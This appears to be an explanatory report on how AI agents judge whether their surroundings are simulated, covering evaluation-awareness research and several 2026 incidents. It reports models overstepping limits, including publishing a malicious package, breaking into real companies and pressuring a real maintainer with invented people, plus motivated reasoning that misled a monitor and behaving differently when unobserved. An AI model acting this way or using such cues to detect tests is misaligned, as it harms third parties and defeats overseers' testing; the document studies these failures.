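Digital signatures, instead, are easy for the agent to check and hard for a simulator to forge. The signer keeps a private key secret and makes a matching public key available to anyone. It uses the private key to compute a number, the signature, from a message. Checking the signature with the public key takes a fraction of a second, but as far as anyone knows, forging one without the private key would take an infeasible amount of computation. If the agent already knows somebody's public key, it can expect a valid signature from them but almost never from a simulator that lacks their private key, so the likelihood ratio can be extremely large.

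A simulator could replay an old signed message, so the agent has to supply something new, such as a random number, for the key's owner to sign. Even then, a valid reply shows only that somebody used the key. The simulator might have passed the number to the real owner and returned the signed reply while inventing everything else, or the owner might be running the simulation.

### What an agent works out and what it is told

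A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement from a recognised authority that a particular public key belongs to that site. In a test by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 came across what looked like a genuine certificate for GitHub, the code-hosting site. It reasoned that either it had reached the real GitHub or the simulation held GitHub's private key. It ruled out the second and concluded that it was on the real site.

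The environment was simulated throughout. Mythos 5 was right that a simulator would struggle to forge the certificate, but it had only read a tool's report about the certificate, which another language model had written. In a different run, Claude Opus 5 considered that the "ok" from a certificate check might have been "itself synthesized". The researchers chose both excerpts for clarity, so the excerpts don't show how often either kind of reasoning occurs.

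A simulator could easily fake a message saying that a digital signature is valid, even though the signature itself is hard to forge. Running a second program to check the first helps little if the simulator writes both outputs. To avoid relying on those outputs, the agent would have to obtain the signature and do the calculation in its own reasoning. For a common type of signature, this takes 17 multiplications of 617-digit numbers, each followed by a long division. A valid result would be strong evidence that the signature is genuine, because an arithmetic mistake would almost never make a forged signature appear valid. An invalid result would be much weaker evidence of forgery, since one wrong digit could cause it.

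An agent's memory can also be written by someone else. When a long task outgrows the amount of text a model can handle, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. Järviniemi and colleagues edited such a summary, and Souly and colleagues started most of their runs from entirely invented ones. One of these described hours of scans, hundreds of thousands of web requests and a long list of failed attacks, none of which had taken place. A note such as "I checked the certificate yesterday" is therefore only as reliable as whoever wrote it.

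An agent can also make mistakes when it works something out directly. In a run that Souly and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra inspected a SHA-256 hash, a kind of file fingerprint usually written as 64 characters. It counted 63 characters and suspected that the hash was "synthetic", but the researchers counted 64. The environment was simulated, so the model's suspicion was correct, but its miscount was not evidence for it.

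Even a small error rate can greatly weaken the evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 1% of the hashes in a simulation have 63 characters instead of 64, that none do in reality, and that the model miscounts a correct hash as 63 characters 2% of the time. If the model never miscounted, a count of 63 would prove that it was in a simulation. With the miscounts, it would get 63 about 3% of the time in a simulation and 2% of the time in reality, for a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If it counted the same hash twice and its errors were independent, two counts of 63 would have a ratio of about 25. In practice, though, a model may well make the same mistake twice on the same string.

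GPT-6 Astra was right about another flaw, a bug in the code of a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors). Real websites have bugs too, so the strength of this evidence depends on how long such a bug would survive on a site with real users. Bostrom similarly argues that we should expect people to report "glitches in the Matrix" even if nobody is simulating us, because people hallucinate, misremember and sometimes lie.

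### Looking for a simulation in physics

In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) asked whether our universe could show signs of being a simulation. Physicists in their field simulate the strong nuclear force, which binds protons and neutrons together, by replacing continuous space with a grid of points, in volumes only a few times wider than a proton. Beane and colleagues supposed that somebody had simulated our universe in the same way, using a cubic grid and the simplest version of the technique.

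If space were simulated on a grid of points, the grid would limit how much energy a particle could have, and the limit would be lower if the points were further apart. Cosmic rays, the particles that reach Earth from space, have energies of up to around 10^20 electronvolts, so the spacing could be no more than about 10^−27 metres. A cubic grid also has preferred directions, because travelling along an edge differs from travelling along a diagonal. If the spacing were close to 10^−27 metres, the most energetic cosmic rays would arrive unevenly across the sky, in a pattern that reflected the cubic shape of the grid. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of technology in space, includes this pattern among those astronomers could look for.

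The test covers only a narrow range of grids. Protons with more than about 5 × 10^19 electronvolts lose energy by colliding with the microwave radiation that fills space. If the grid were much finer than the limit, these collisions would remove the particles energetic enough to reveal it. Beane and colleagues add that better simulation techniques, which physicists already use, would hide many of the other traces of a grid. They think that probably only the earliest simulations would lack these techniques.

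Bostrom thinks that superintelligent simulators would be unlikely to use a uniform grid across the whole observable universe, because it would waste a huge amount of computation. If so, an even pattern of cosmic rays is about as likely in a simulation as outside one, and finding it would barely change the odds that we live in a simulation. An uneven pattern would be more interesting but still ambiguous. Beane and colleagues note that a background field with a preferred direction could also produce one, and space might have a grid structure that nobody programmed.

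Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, argues from the cost of computation. Physics sets an upper limit on the information that a region of space can hold and a lower limit on the energy needed to erase one bit. Vazza combines the two to estimate what a simulation would require:

- Simulating the observable universe in full detail would take about 10^30 times as much energy as the observable universe contains.
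- Simulating only the Earth in full detail would take roughly enough energy to pull the Milky Way apart, and about the same again for every time step.
- A coarser Earth, just detailed enough to account for the most energetic neutrinos that pass through it, would need only about two minutes of the Sun's output to set up. But even a computer made from a black hole, the fastest that physics allows, would take more than a million years to simulate one second.

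Bostrom replies that such critiques "miss the point", since his argument already lets simulators skip whatever nobody observes. Edge and Brown (2026) replied to Vazza in a commentary with the same title. According to Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they argue that a simulator doesn't have to run the unobserved interior of the Earth at any resolution. This seems right about the neutrinos, because people have only detector readings, and a simulator could invent consistent readings without tracking each particle through the planet.

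A simulator can't invent every result, though. Simulism quotes an exception from Bostrom's original paper for machines that use microscopic processes to produce results we can verify. If a computer finds the two prime factors of a very large number, anyone can multiply them to check, so a simulator has to supply the correct factors. Such a result doesn't rule out a simulation, but it does mean that anyone simulating our world has at least enough computing power to factor the number.

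Vazza accepts that the energy argument applies only to simulators whose physics resembles ours. Among a million randomly generated universes with different physical constants, Vazza found some in which the coarse simulation of Earth would be possible. For universes with entirely different laws, Vazza compares us to characters in the video game Pac-Man, who could study their maze forever without learning about gravity.

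Computer science doesn't rule out a simulation either. *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) proves that it is mathematically possible for a computer to simulate the universe that contains it, including the computer itself. The proof assumes that a computer can reproduce the universe's behaviour and that the universe can contain a computer capable of running any program. The simulated and original inhabitants would then be identical, and Wolpert considers it meaningless to ask which of them are "really us". The proof doesn't show that our own physics would allow such a simulation, so it doesn't conflict with Vazza's energy estimates.

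Wolpert also shows that many general questions about simulation are undecidable, meaning no single procedure can answer them correctly in every case, though particular cases may still have answers. Wolpert thinks physical experiments can give partial answers at best, because they depend on assumptions about the simulator, such as that its computer is digital or that its code has bugs. The prior is also a problem, because the formula (1 + TV)/2 assumes even odds. That makes sense for two databases, but Wolpert proves that no prior can give every universe of the kind he considers the same probability.

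### Whether a very capable AI could tell

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, think that such an AI could easily recognise the real world. Their essay *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, responds to a proposal for keeping an AI in check. Developers would train it in a series of ever larger simulations, so that when it finally reached the real world it would suspect another test and behave. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to see through this "with great confidence", and they give three examples of how:

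- The real world is big and detailed enough to explain how the AI came to exist, and it contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run.
- The real world responds intelligently. If the AI made a brilliant trade on the stock market, people might make a billion trades in response, and the developers could not convincingly fake them all.
- The laws of physics are simple and complete, unlike the rules of a video game with an AI added to it.

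These are good reasons to doubt that developers could fool a superintelligence with an invented world. They are much less useful for recognising a small simulation inside the real world, which is what most AI tests are. A practice database runs on real computers in a universe with simple laws, and its developers can fill it with real documents that correctly explain where AI comes from. The AI could be certain that humans had built it on Earth and still not know whether the database it was using was live.

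The stock market example is stronger because the market's response depends on what the AI has just done, so the developers can't use a recording. Its strength depends on what the AI can see. An AI that could inspect companies, question traders and track individual orders would be very hard to deceive. One that saw only a price every minute would be easier to deceive, because the developers would have to fake only the price, not the billion trades behind it. Either way, the AI would need to know how real people would react to a trade that no human could have planned.

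Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a superintelligence might wonder about simulators outside the universe, whose resources it could not estimate. They argue that it would have no particular reason to think such beings cared how it treated humans. Its confidence that it had left the developers' simulations would rest on its estimate of how much human developers can fake.

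## How well language models tell tests from real use

Current language models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and this already causes problems for their developers. Developers decide whether a model is safe to release partly by testing it. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is.

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's belief that it is being tested. Simulation awareness is the belief that its surroundings or tool results are simulated. Either belief can be wrong, and a model can have one without the other. It might suspect that a maths question comes from an exam without doubting its calculator's results, or it might notice that a database is a practice copy and still assume that a real user needs help with it.

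A third kind, deployment awareness, is the recognition that an interaction is real. A model might usually be unsure but occasionally see something that a test would almost never contain, such as years of detailed correspondence from one company. If a model with harmful aims misbehaved only when it was sure that its actions had real effects, it would pass every test that left it unsure, even if it never recognised a test. Most of the studies below measure suspicion of tests, so they provide little evidence about how often a model could be sure that a situation is real.

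### Asking, reading and probing

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask a model, after it finishes a task, whether the task was a test, or to show it two transcripts and ask which one came from a test. An early study by Joe Needham and colleagues in 2025 used direct questions and found that models could tell the difference fairly well. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) lists testing jargon, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges among the signs of a test.

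Nguyen and colleagues point out that a question such as "Does this look like a test?" is itself a sign of a test. Such a question also measures what a model can infer when prompted, which it may not have inferred during the task. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a check of whether a model behaves as intended) in only 2% of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time.

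Researchers can instead search a model's chain of thought for suspicions that it raises unprompted. This misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down, and sometimes the chain of thought isn't available. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* recorded no unprompted suspicion from OpenAI's GPT-5, but its researchers could not see that model's reasoning. Souly and colleagues had full access to GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, but they found that their search tools sometimes missed its statements about simulation because the reasoning was so unlike that of earlier models. Counting every mention of a test as a belief would overstate suspicion, since models in the case study often raised the possibility of a test and later reasoned confidently as though the situation were real.

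*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats unprompted mentions of being tested as a lower bound on a model's awareness, and its ability to tell test transcripts from real ones when asked as closer to an upper bound. For Mythos 5, these figures are 2% and 45%, so how aware it is remains quite uncertain.

The third method looks inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple calculation that tries to read one piece of information from them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the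 second set of activations from the first and averaged the differences, which gave them a direction that runs from "test" to "real use". They then scaled it to length one. A new prompt's score is

score = activations · direction

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A higher score means that the prompt looks more like real use.

The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen real prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen test prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

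A probe can be used without questioning the model or having it write out a chain of thought, but it will pick up anything that differs between the two groups of prompts. If the tests contain more maths, a probe that detects maths will seem to detect tests. Nguyen and colleagues checked for some simple confusions of this kind in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Their chosen probe had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for sorting prompts by length, 0.60 for counting special characters and 0.52 for a random direction. The probe still classed some real users' maths questions as tests because they resembled benchmark problems.

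A model may also contain information that it doesn't use. Heidari and colleagues gave six models 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty, and had another model rate each response from 0 to 3 for signs of evaluation awareness. Every model's probe could separate tests from real use, with an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer, but the rater gave a 0 to at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The correlation between the probe's score for a prompt and the rating was weak. It never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than a random direction could achieve. All of these prompts came from a test and few responses scored above 0, so the probes had little variation to predict. Still, a developer could not have substituted one measure for the other.

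The direction seems to have some effect on what models write. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of four models towards "test" as the models responded, the average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Stronger pushes sometimes made the responses useless.

### Whether larger models are more aware

Nguyen and colleagues also ran their probe on four sets of prompts that researchers use to study deception. It classified 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in three of the sets as tests, and 37% in the fourth, which had short prompts describing realistic situations.

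Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, probed 15 models with between 270 million and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. They reported that awareness of being tested follows a power law, in which each doubling in model size multiplies awareness by the same factor. If this pattern holds, developers could forecast how quickly such tests will lose their value. But the main analysis left out Alibaba's Qwen models, which did not become more aware with size, and there was evidence that they had seen some benchmarks in training.

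Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, looked at more sizes within each family and put Qwen back in. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the benchmark used. Manek also asked each model directly whether the same 400 prompts came from tests or real use, with half of each kind. These are seven of the eleven models:

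| Model | Parameters | Probe AUROC | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.87 | 51% |

In the Gemma family, awareness falls on both measures as models get larger. The smallest Llama had the best probe result of any model, but its answers were no better than guesses, and only 60% of them were usable. These results are strong evidence against a single scaling law for all models. They are weaker evidence about the most capable models of 2026, which are much larger and which outsiders usually cannot probe.

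### What models suspect during tests

Models that are told they are in real use still assign some probability to being tested. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) gave several models standing instructions saying that they were deployed, and asked whether the exchange was a test or real use. The models put the probability of a test at between 15% and 55%. The figures were similar or higher with no instructions.

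Baek and colleagues expected a model that believed its instructions to estimate a near-zero chance that it was being tested. But a tester can write "you are deployed" as easily as a developer can, and in this experiment a tester wrote it. The sentence should have lowered the models' estimates only if it is more common in real use than in tests.

Baek and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 pairs of paragraphs, one in the style of an AI researcher, with technical terms and citations, and one in the style of an ordinary user. The researcher's style raised the probability that models assigned to being tested by 13 to 27 percentage points. Models that reasoned before answering also assigned probabilities 9 to 31 points higher than versions of the same models that did not. Some of the reasoning models treated a very thorough or tidy request as evidence of a test. That could be a good clue, but it would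 also make them more likely to mistake a careful researcher's real request for a test.

The robot safety test *SayDo* gives models a harmless-sounding instruction in a scene with a hidden hazard. In early versions, models often suspected a test because the hazard appeared at once, so the designer, Benjamin Alt, added one or two harmless chores before each hazardous task. In the final version, models whose reasoning was visible suspected a test in 19% of episodes in which they gave a single answer and 6% of those in which they controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the two GPT models rarely returned any reasoning to check.

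DeepSeek's model acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of episodes where it did not. Suspicion may have made it more careful, or more obvious hazards in some episodes may have made it both more suspicious and more careful.

Järviniemi and colleagues measured simulation awareness in eight models, using 100 cybersecurity scenarios in which another language model invented every tool result. They counted a model as stating that its results were fabricated only if it seemed to accept this, not if it merely raised the possibility. GPT-6 Astra met this standard in 89% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24%, and the other six models in less than 10%. Every model except GPT-6 Astra was more likely to state that services such as GitHub were real than that they were simulated.

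GPT-6 Astra was therefore right far more often than the others, although some of its reasons were wrong, such as its miscount of a file fingerprint. A model that called every tool result fabricated would have scored 100% on this measure. To judge how well GPT-6 Astra can tell fabricated results from real ones, researchers would also need to know how often it calls real results fabricated in similar tasks.

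### Suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings

A model can suspect a test because the task is unusual or because the surroundings are unrealistic. To separate the two causes, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* collected records of AISI staff using Claude Code for ordinary work and summarised the task in each. Models then carried out the same tasks in a simulator, where another language model played the user and wrote the tool results. Since the tasks were the same, any remaining difference between the real and simulated sessions came from the surroundings.

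When models saw a real record and a simulated one side by side, the best model identified the simulation 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. The simulator was an improved version of Petri, an open-source testing tool, and used instructions and tools copied from Claude Code.

The researchers then used the same simulator for their main tests, which gave a model the chance to sabotage AI safety research. Models could still tell these tests from the staff's ordinary work, and often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive or high-stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36% of these scenarios when it reasoned first, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17%.

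More convincing tool results would not remove this kind of suspicion. A model that has never had the chance to sabotage safety research in real use has good reason to think such a chance is a test. According to the case study, this suspicion does less damage if the same tasks also come up in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there and might behave the same way. That argument does not apply to rare, high-stakes situations that developers have so far seen only in tests.

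### Bringing tests closer to real use

Developers can make test tasks realistic by reusing real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this, removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user message. A model then wrote the next reply. Developers can use this method to see how an unreleased model would respond to real requests.

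To measure suspicion, Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. They also searched the chain of thought, where GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of conventional alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. Replayed conversations were much closer to real use, with rates within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on these two measures and on a third that counted reasoning about oversight in general.

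Replaying works less well when a model uses tools. The old conversation has no result for a command that the old model never ran, and letting an unreleased model loose on live systems could cause the very harm that the test is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model write the results, and tried this on records of OpenAI staff using a programming agent. They showed a second model one real continuation and one simulated one, and asked which was real. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulator could consult:

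- the original conversation
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool results
- read-only versions of online services

This shows that one particular judge could not tell the difference. Williams and colleagues had adjusted the simulator over eight rounds to fool that judge, while also improving the judge. A more capable model might notice something it missed.

Tests of rare behaviour usually have to start from an invented scenario. To make these tests more realistic, Ahlqvist and colleagues used extra computation at each step. The simulator drafted several versions of its next message or tool result, a copy of the model under test criticised them, and the simulator continued with the most realistic one. They then asked the model whether a finished test or a real conversation was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the test 26% of the time, up from 10%, and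 Claude Opus 4.8 chose it 7% of the time, up from 2%. In coding tests, running the model inside a real programming agent such as Claude Code also helped, raising the rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8.

These figures are well below the 50% expected if the model could not tell tests from real use. Part of the gap probably comes from the tasks, because most real conversations lack the kind of temptation an alignment test needs. The improved tests also drifted from their original scenarios, especially with GPT-5.5, so some of the added realism came from changing what was tested.

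### False alarms

A model that mistakes real use for a test can do more harm than one that misses a test, because it may treat real people as though they were invented. Williams and colleagues found that many of the real conversations GPT-5.2 labelled as tests came from people who wanted help with schoolwork or were trying out what the model could do. The label was arguably half right for the second group, since they were real users who were testing the model.

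Models also sometimes mistake real use for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its own internal use of a model. That rate is low, but it would amount to 7,600 cases in a million.

Dates are another cause. In November 2025, users reported that Google's Gemini 3 refused to accept the current date, and Mythos 5 later took the year 2026 as a sign of a simulation. A model's training data end before its release, and people may use it for years afterward, so the true date is almost always later than the training data suggest, both in tests and in real use. A surprising date therefore has a likelihood ratio close to one and should hardly change the model's estimate of whether it is being tested.

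Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags if tests are rare. Suppose that a model correctly flags 90% of tests but also flags 20% of real conversations, and that 1% of its conversations are tests. In 10,000 conversations:

- 100 are tests, and the model flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are real, and the model flags 1,980 of them.

Only 90 of the 2,070 flagged conversations are tests, or about 4%. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 90/20, or 4.5, so it raises the odds of a test from 1:99 to 4.5:99. For half the flagged conversations to be tests, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 0.9%.

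GPT-5.2 did much better than this invented model, flagging at least 98.9% of conventional tests and wrongly flagging 5.38% of real use. But at the same base rate of 1%, only about 16% of its flags would be correct. This can happen even with a high AUROC, because AUROC does not depend on how common tests are.

The base rate can also be high. In the earlier example of a developer's logs, 90% of the episodes with a tool for deleting records were tests. A flag from the invented model would then be right about 98% of the time, but an episode it didn't flag would have only a 47% chance of being real.

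## Models that took the real internet for a simulation

In 2026, language models attacked real organisations because they mistook the real internet for a simulation. This happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a target computer to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Developers use these exercises to measure a model's hacking ability before releasing it.

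Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described how three Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity exercises and broken into the systems of three organisations. The instructions told every model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises.

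Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. An internal research model lost contact with its target, searched for it, and broke into an unrelated company's system. Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name nearly matched that of the exercise's fictional target.

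### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

The July account mostly blamed the set-up. The models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they met were simulated. Exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target would not by itself show a model that it had left the exercise. Anthropic was encouraged that the research model, its newest, stopped once it recognised a real company.

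Some of the reasoning Anthropic quoted does not fit this explanation well. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that it was in a simulation after all, because the date was in 2026 and it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' genuine certificates.

By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described two failings in the models themselves: motivated reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment and withdrew the July explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed when its only evidence was what they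 had said they believed.

Only Mythos 5 and the research model took the internet for a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was dealing with was real and assumed it was taking part in the exercise. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside machines. That model also treated the machines as part of the exercise, but never described them as simulated.

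### The same evidence, one piece at a time

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet by showing each tool result from the incident, on its own, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified only three results, or roughly 1%, as real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%.

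This comparison is a little unfair to Mythos 5. The copies were answering a direct question, while the original had to raise the question itself. The original had also been told in its instructions that there was no internet access, and the copies had not seen those instructions. A model told this should start with a low probability that a system is real.

A model should still let each result raise its probability that the system is real. Suppose it starts at 1% and sees ten independent results, each twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. Together they multiply its odds by 2^10, or 1,024, which raises the probability to about 91%. A model that compares each result separately with the original 1% will dismiss all ten. Many of the results in the incident came over the same connection, so they were not independent and would have raised the probability more slowly.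 Even so, the run lasted for hours and Mythos 5 hardly changed its estimate.

The research model provides a fairer comparison, because it spent a long stretch of its run testing whether the internet was real. It found evidence for both answers. A certificate matched the genuine one exactly, but one reply seemed to arrive too fast to have crossed a real network. Separate copies of the model judged that 66% of this evidence pointed to the real internet. The original had read 31% of it that way, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

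As its run went on, Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic measured this by pausing the record at many points and asking the model. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and to almost zero by the time it published the package. The evidence can't explain the fall, because the model was encountering more and more signs of the real internet. One possible cause is that its context was filling up with its own earlier statements that everything was simulated.

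### Adding evidence changed what the models said more than what they did

Anthropic then replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with altered tool results, adding either signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, or signs of a fake one. At the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs of a real system raised how often it said that the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. It took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with either kind of evidence. In one, it wrote that it was looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

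An unambiguous statement worked much better. Anthropic added a line to a tool result saying that the machine was a live host on the public internet and not an emulated service. Mythos 5 then never tried to upload the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

In another set of replays, a user message reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model builds up momentum, so that a few turns of its own activity are enough to outweigh an instruction.

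The research model's decision to stop, which had reassured Anthropic in July, was unusual. In replays from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never backed off when the company's name was replaced with a fictitious one. When Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it backed off every time. So the model's belief about whether the situation was real affected its behaviour, but the company's name was rarely enough to convince it.

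For Opus 4.7, which already thought its target was real, permission mattered more than further evidence that the company existed. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays, and in 67% when a registration record showed an established business. A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. A firmer message from the user cut the rate to zero.

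### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In a similar case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), testers had deliberately turned on internet access so that models could download tools, so a misconfigured connection can't explain what happened. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. In ten of them, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

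The set-up contributed to the behaviour here too. In a number of runs, faulty instructions led the model to think the exercise had no solution within its rules. But AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs with correct instructions. In August, AISI said it could not be certain what the model had believed.

For their simulated continuations of this run, Järviniemi and colleagues prepared 16 edits to the summary of the model's earlier work. The edits made it clearer that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. According to one edit, the attack would affect real people, and according to another, the maintainer was not an authorised target. The researchers then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

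After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. That is worrying after such a plain instruction, though the instruction was far more effective at stopping attacks than the 16 statements of fact.

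Other models showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. Six of the seven that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would hurt real people. The size of the gap depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

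### Clues that fit either story

Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real, and judged 15 kinds of argument in the answers clearly invalid. The most common, which they list at 90% of responses, relied on the file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though a human developer could also have one. Mythos 5 thought the exercise's designers had planted the file as bait.

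Other arguments were circular. Mythos 5 reasoned that the maintainer must be staged because the exercise had to have a reliable solution, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. It also noted that the project suited the theme of the exercise, but it had found the project by searching for that theme.

All of the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is partly to be expected, because the maintainer was real, so a model arguing for that answer had plenty of good arguments and less need of bad ones. Two other findings are harder to explain as honest mistakes. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause. It also gave more of them as its attack went on, although the new tool results counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs,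 according to another model that judged them without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning.

### Error, rationalisation or indifference

Mythos 5 may simply have been wrong. Its instructions in Anthropic's exercise were false, and it gave up its original plan when a tool result plainly contradicted them. Its training may also have led it to expect simulations. Anthropic says that many of its training environments are simulated, so its models may lean towards thinking they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In one training task, Mythos 5 paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning correctly that it was in a sandbox. It had learned, or was learning, to treat that as permission.

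Mythos 5's behaviour suggests rationalisation, meaning that the model's plan was shaping its view of the evidence. A high prior probability of being in a simulation would explain why it was slow to change its conclusion, but not why it became more certain as contrary evidence accumulated, or why its answers depended on who would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary follow-up answers, and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not see. When it acknowledged some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the acknowledgement 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

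Anthropic also looked inside Mythos 5 for doubts that the model had not written down. One tool describes the model's activations in words. Mythos 5 referred to a simulation in 234 of its actions, and for 44 of them (19%), the tool's description indicated that something was real. A second tool found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in the text where the model was calling its environment simulated, compared with 8.2% elsewhere. The first tool's descriptions are sometimes fabricated, and the difference found by the second is small. Anthropic regards both results as weak evidence and found nothing to show that the model knew it was being misleading.

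The same tool described some of the model's follow-up answers as building a justification for continuing. But the tool may just have been describing the text, since the model was arguing that its surroundings were simulated and was probably going to continue.

Another possibility is that the model's choices depended little on whether it thought its surroundings were real. Anthropic found five places where Mythos 5 noted signs that they were real and remarked that its next step would work either way. After reaching the internet, it never systematically tested whether the internet was real. In the AISI replays, it continued even when it would have said that a real person would be hurt. But none of the five remarks came while it was considering a harmful action, and if its choices hadn't depended on this at all, it would not have looked for a simulated place to upload its package.

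These explanations can be combined. The results fit a model that would avoid harming people if it were sure they were real, but that gave almost no weight to a chance of harm and tended to find reasons to dismiss it. Such a model would not need to lie about its beliefs, because they would hardly affect its actions until the evidence became overwhelming.

A model's reasoning can also mislead a system that monitors it. Anthropic used one of its monitors, which relies on another language model, to check the record of the Mythos 5 incident for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning in the record led it to treat them as having no real consequences. When the reasoning was removed, it flagged about half.

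### Follow-up tests that were themselves simulated

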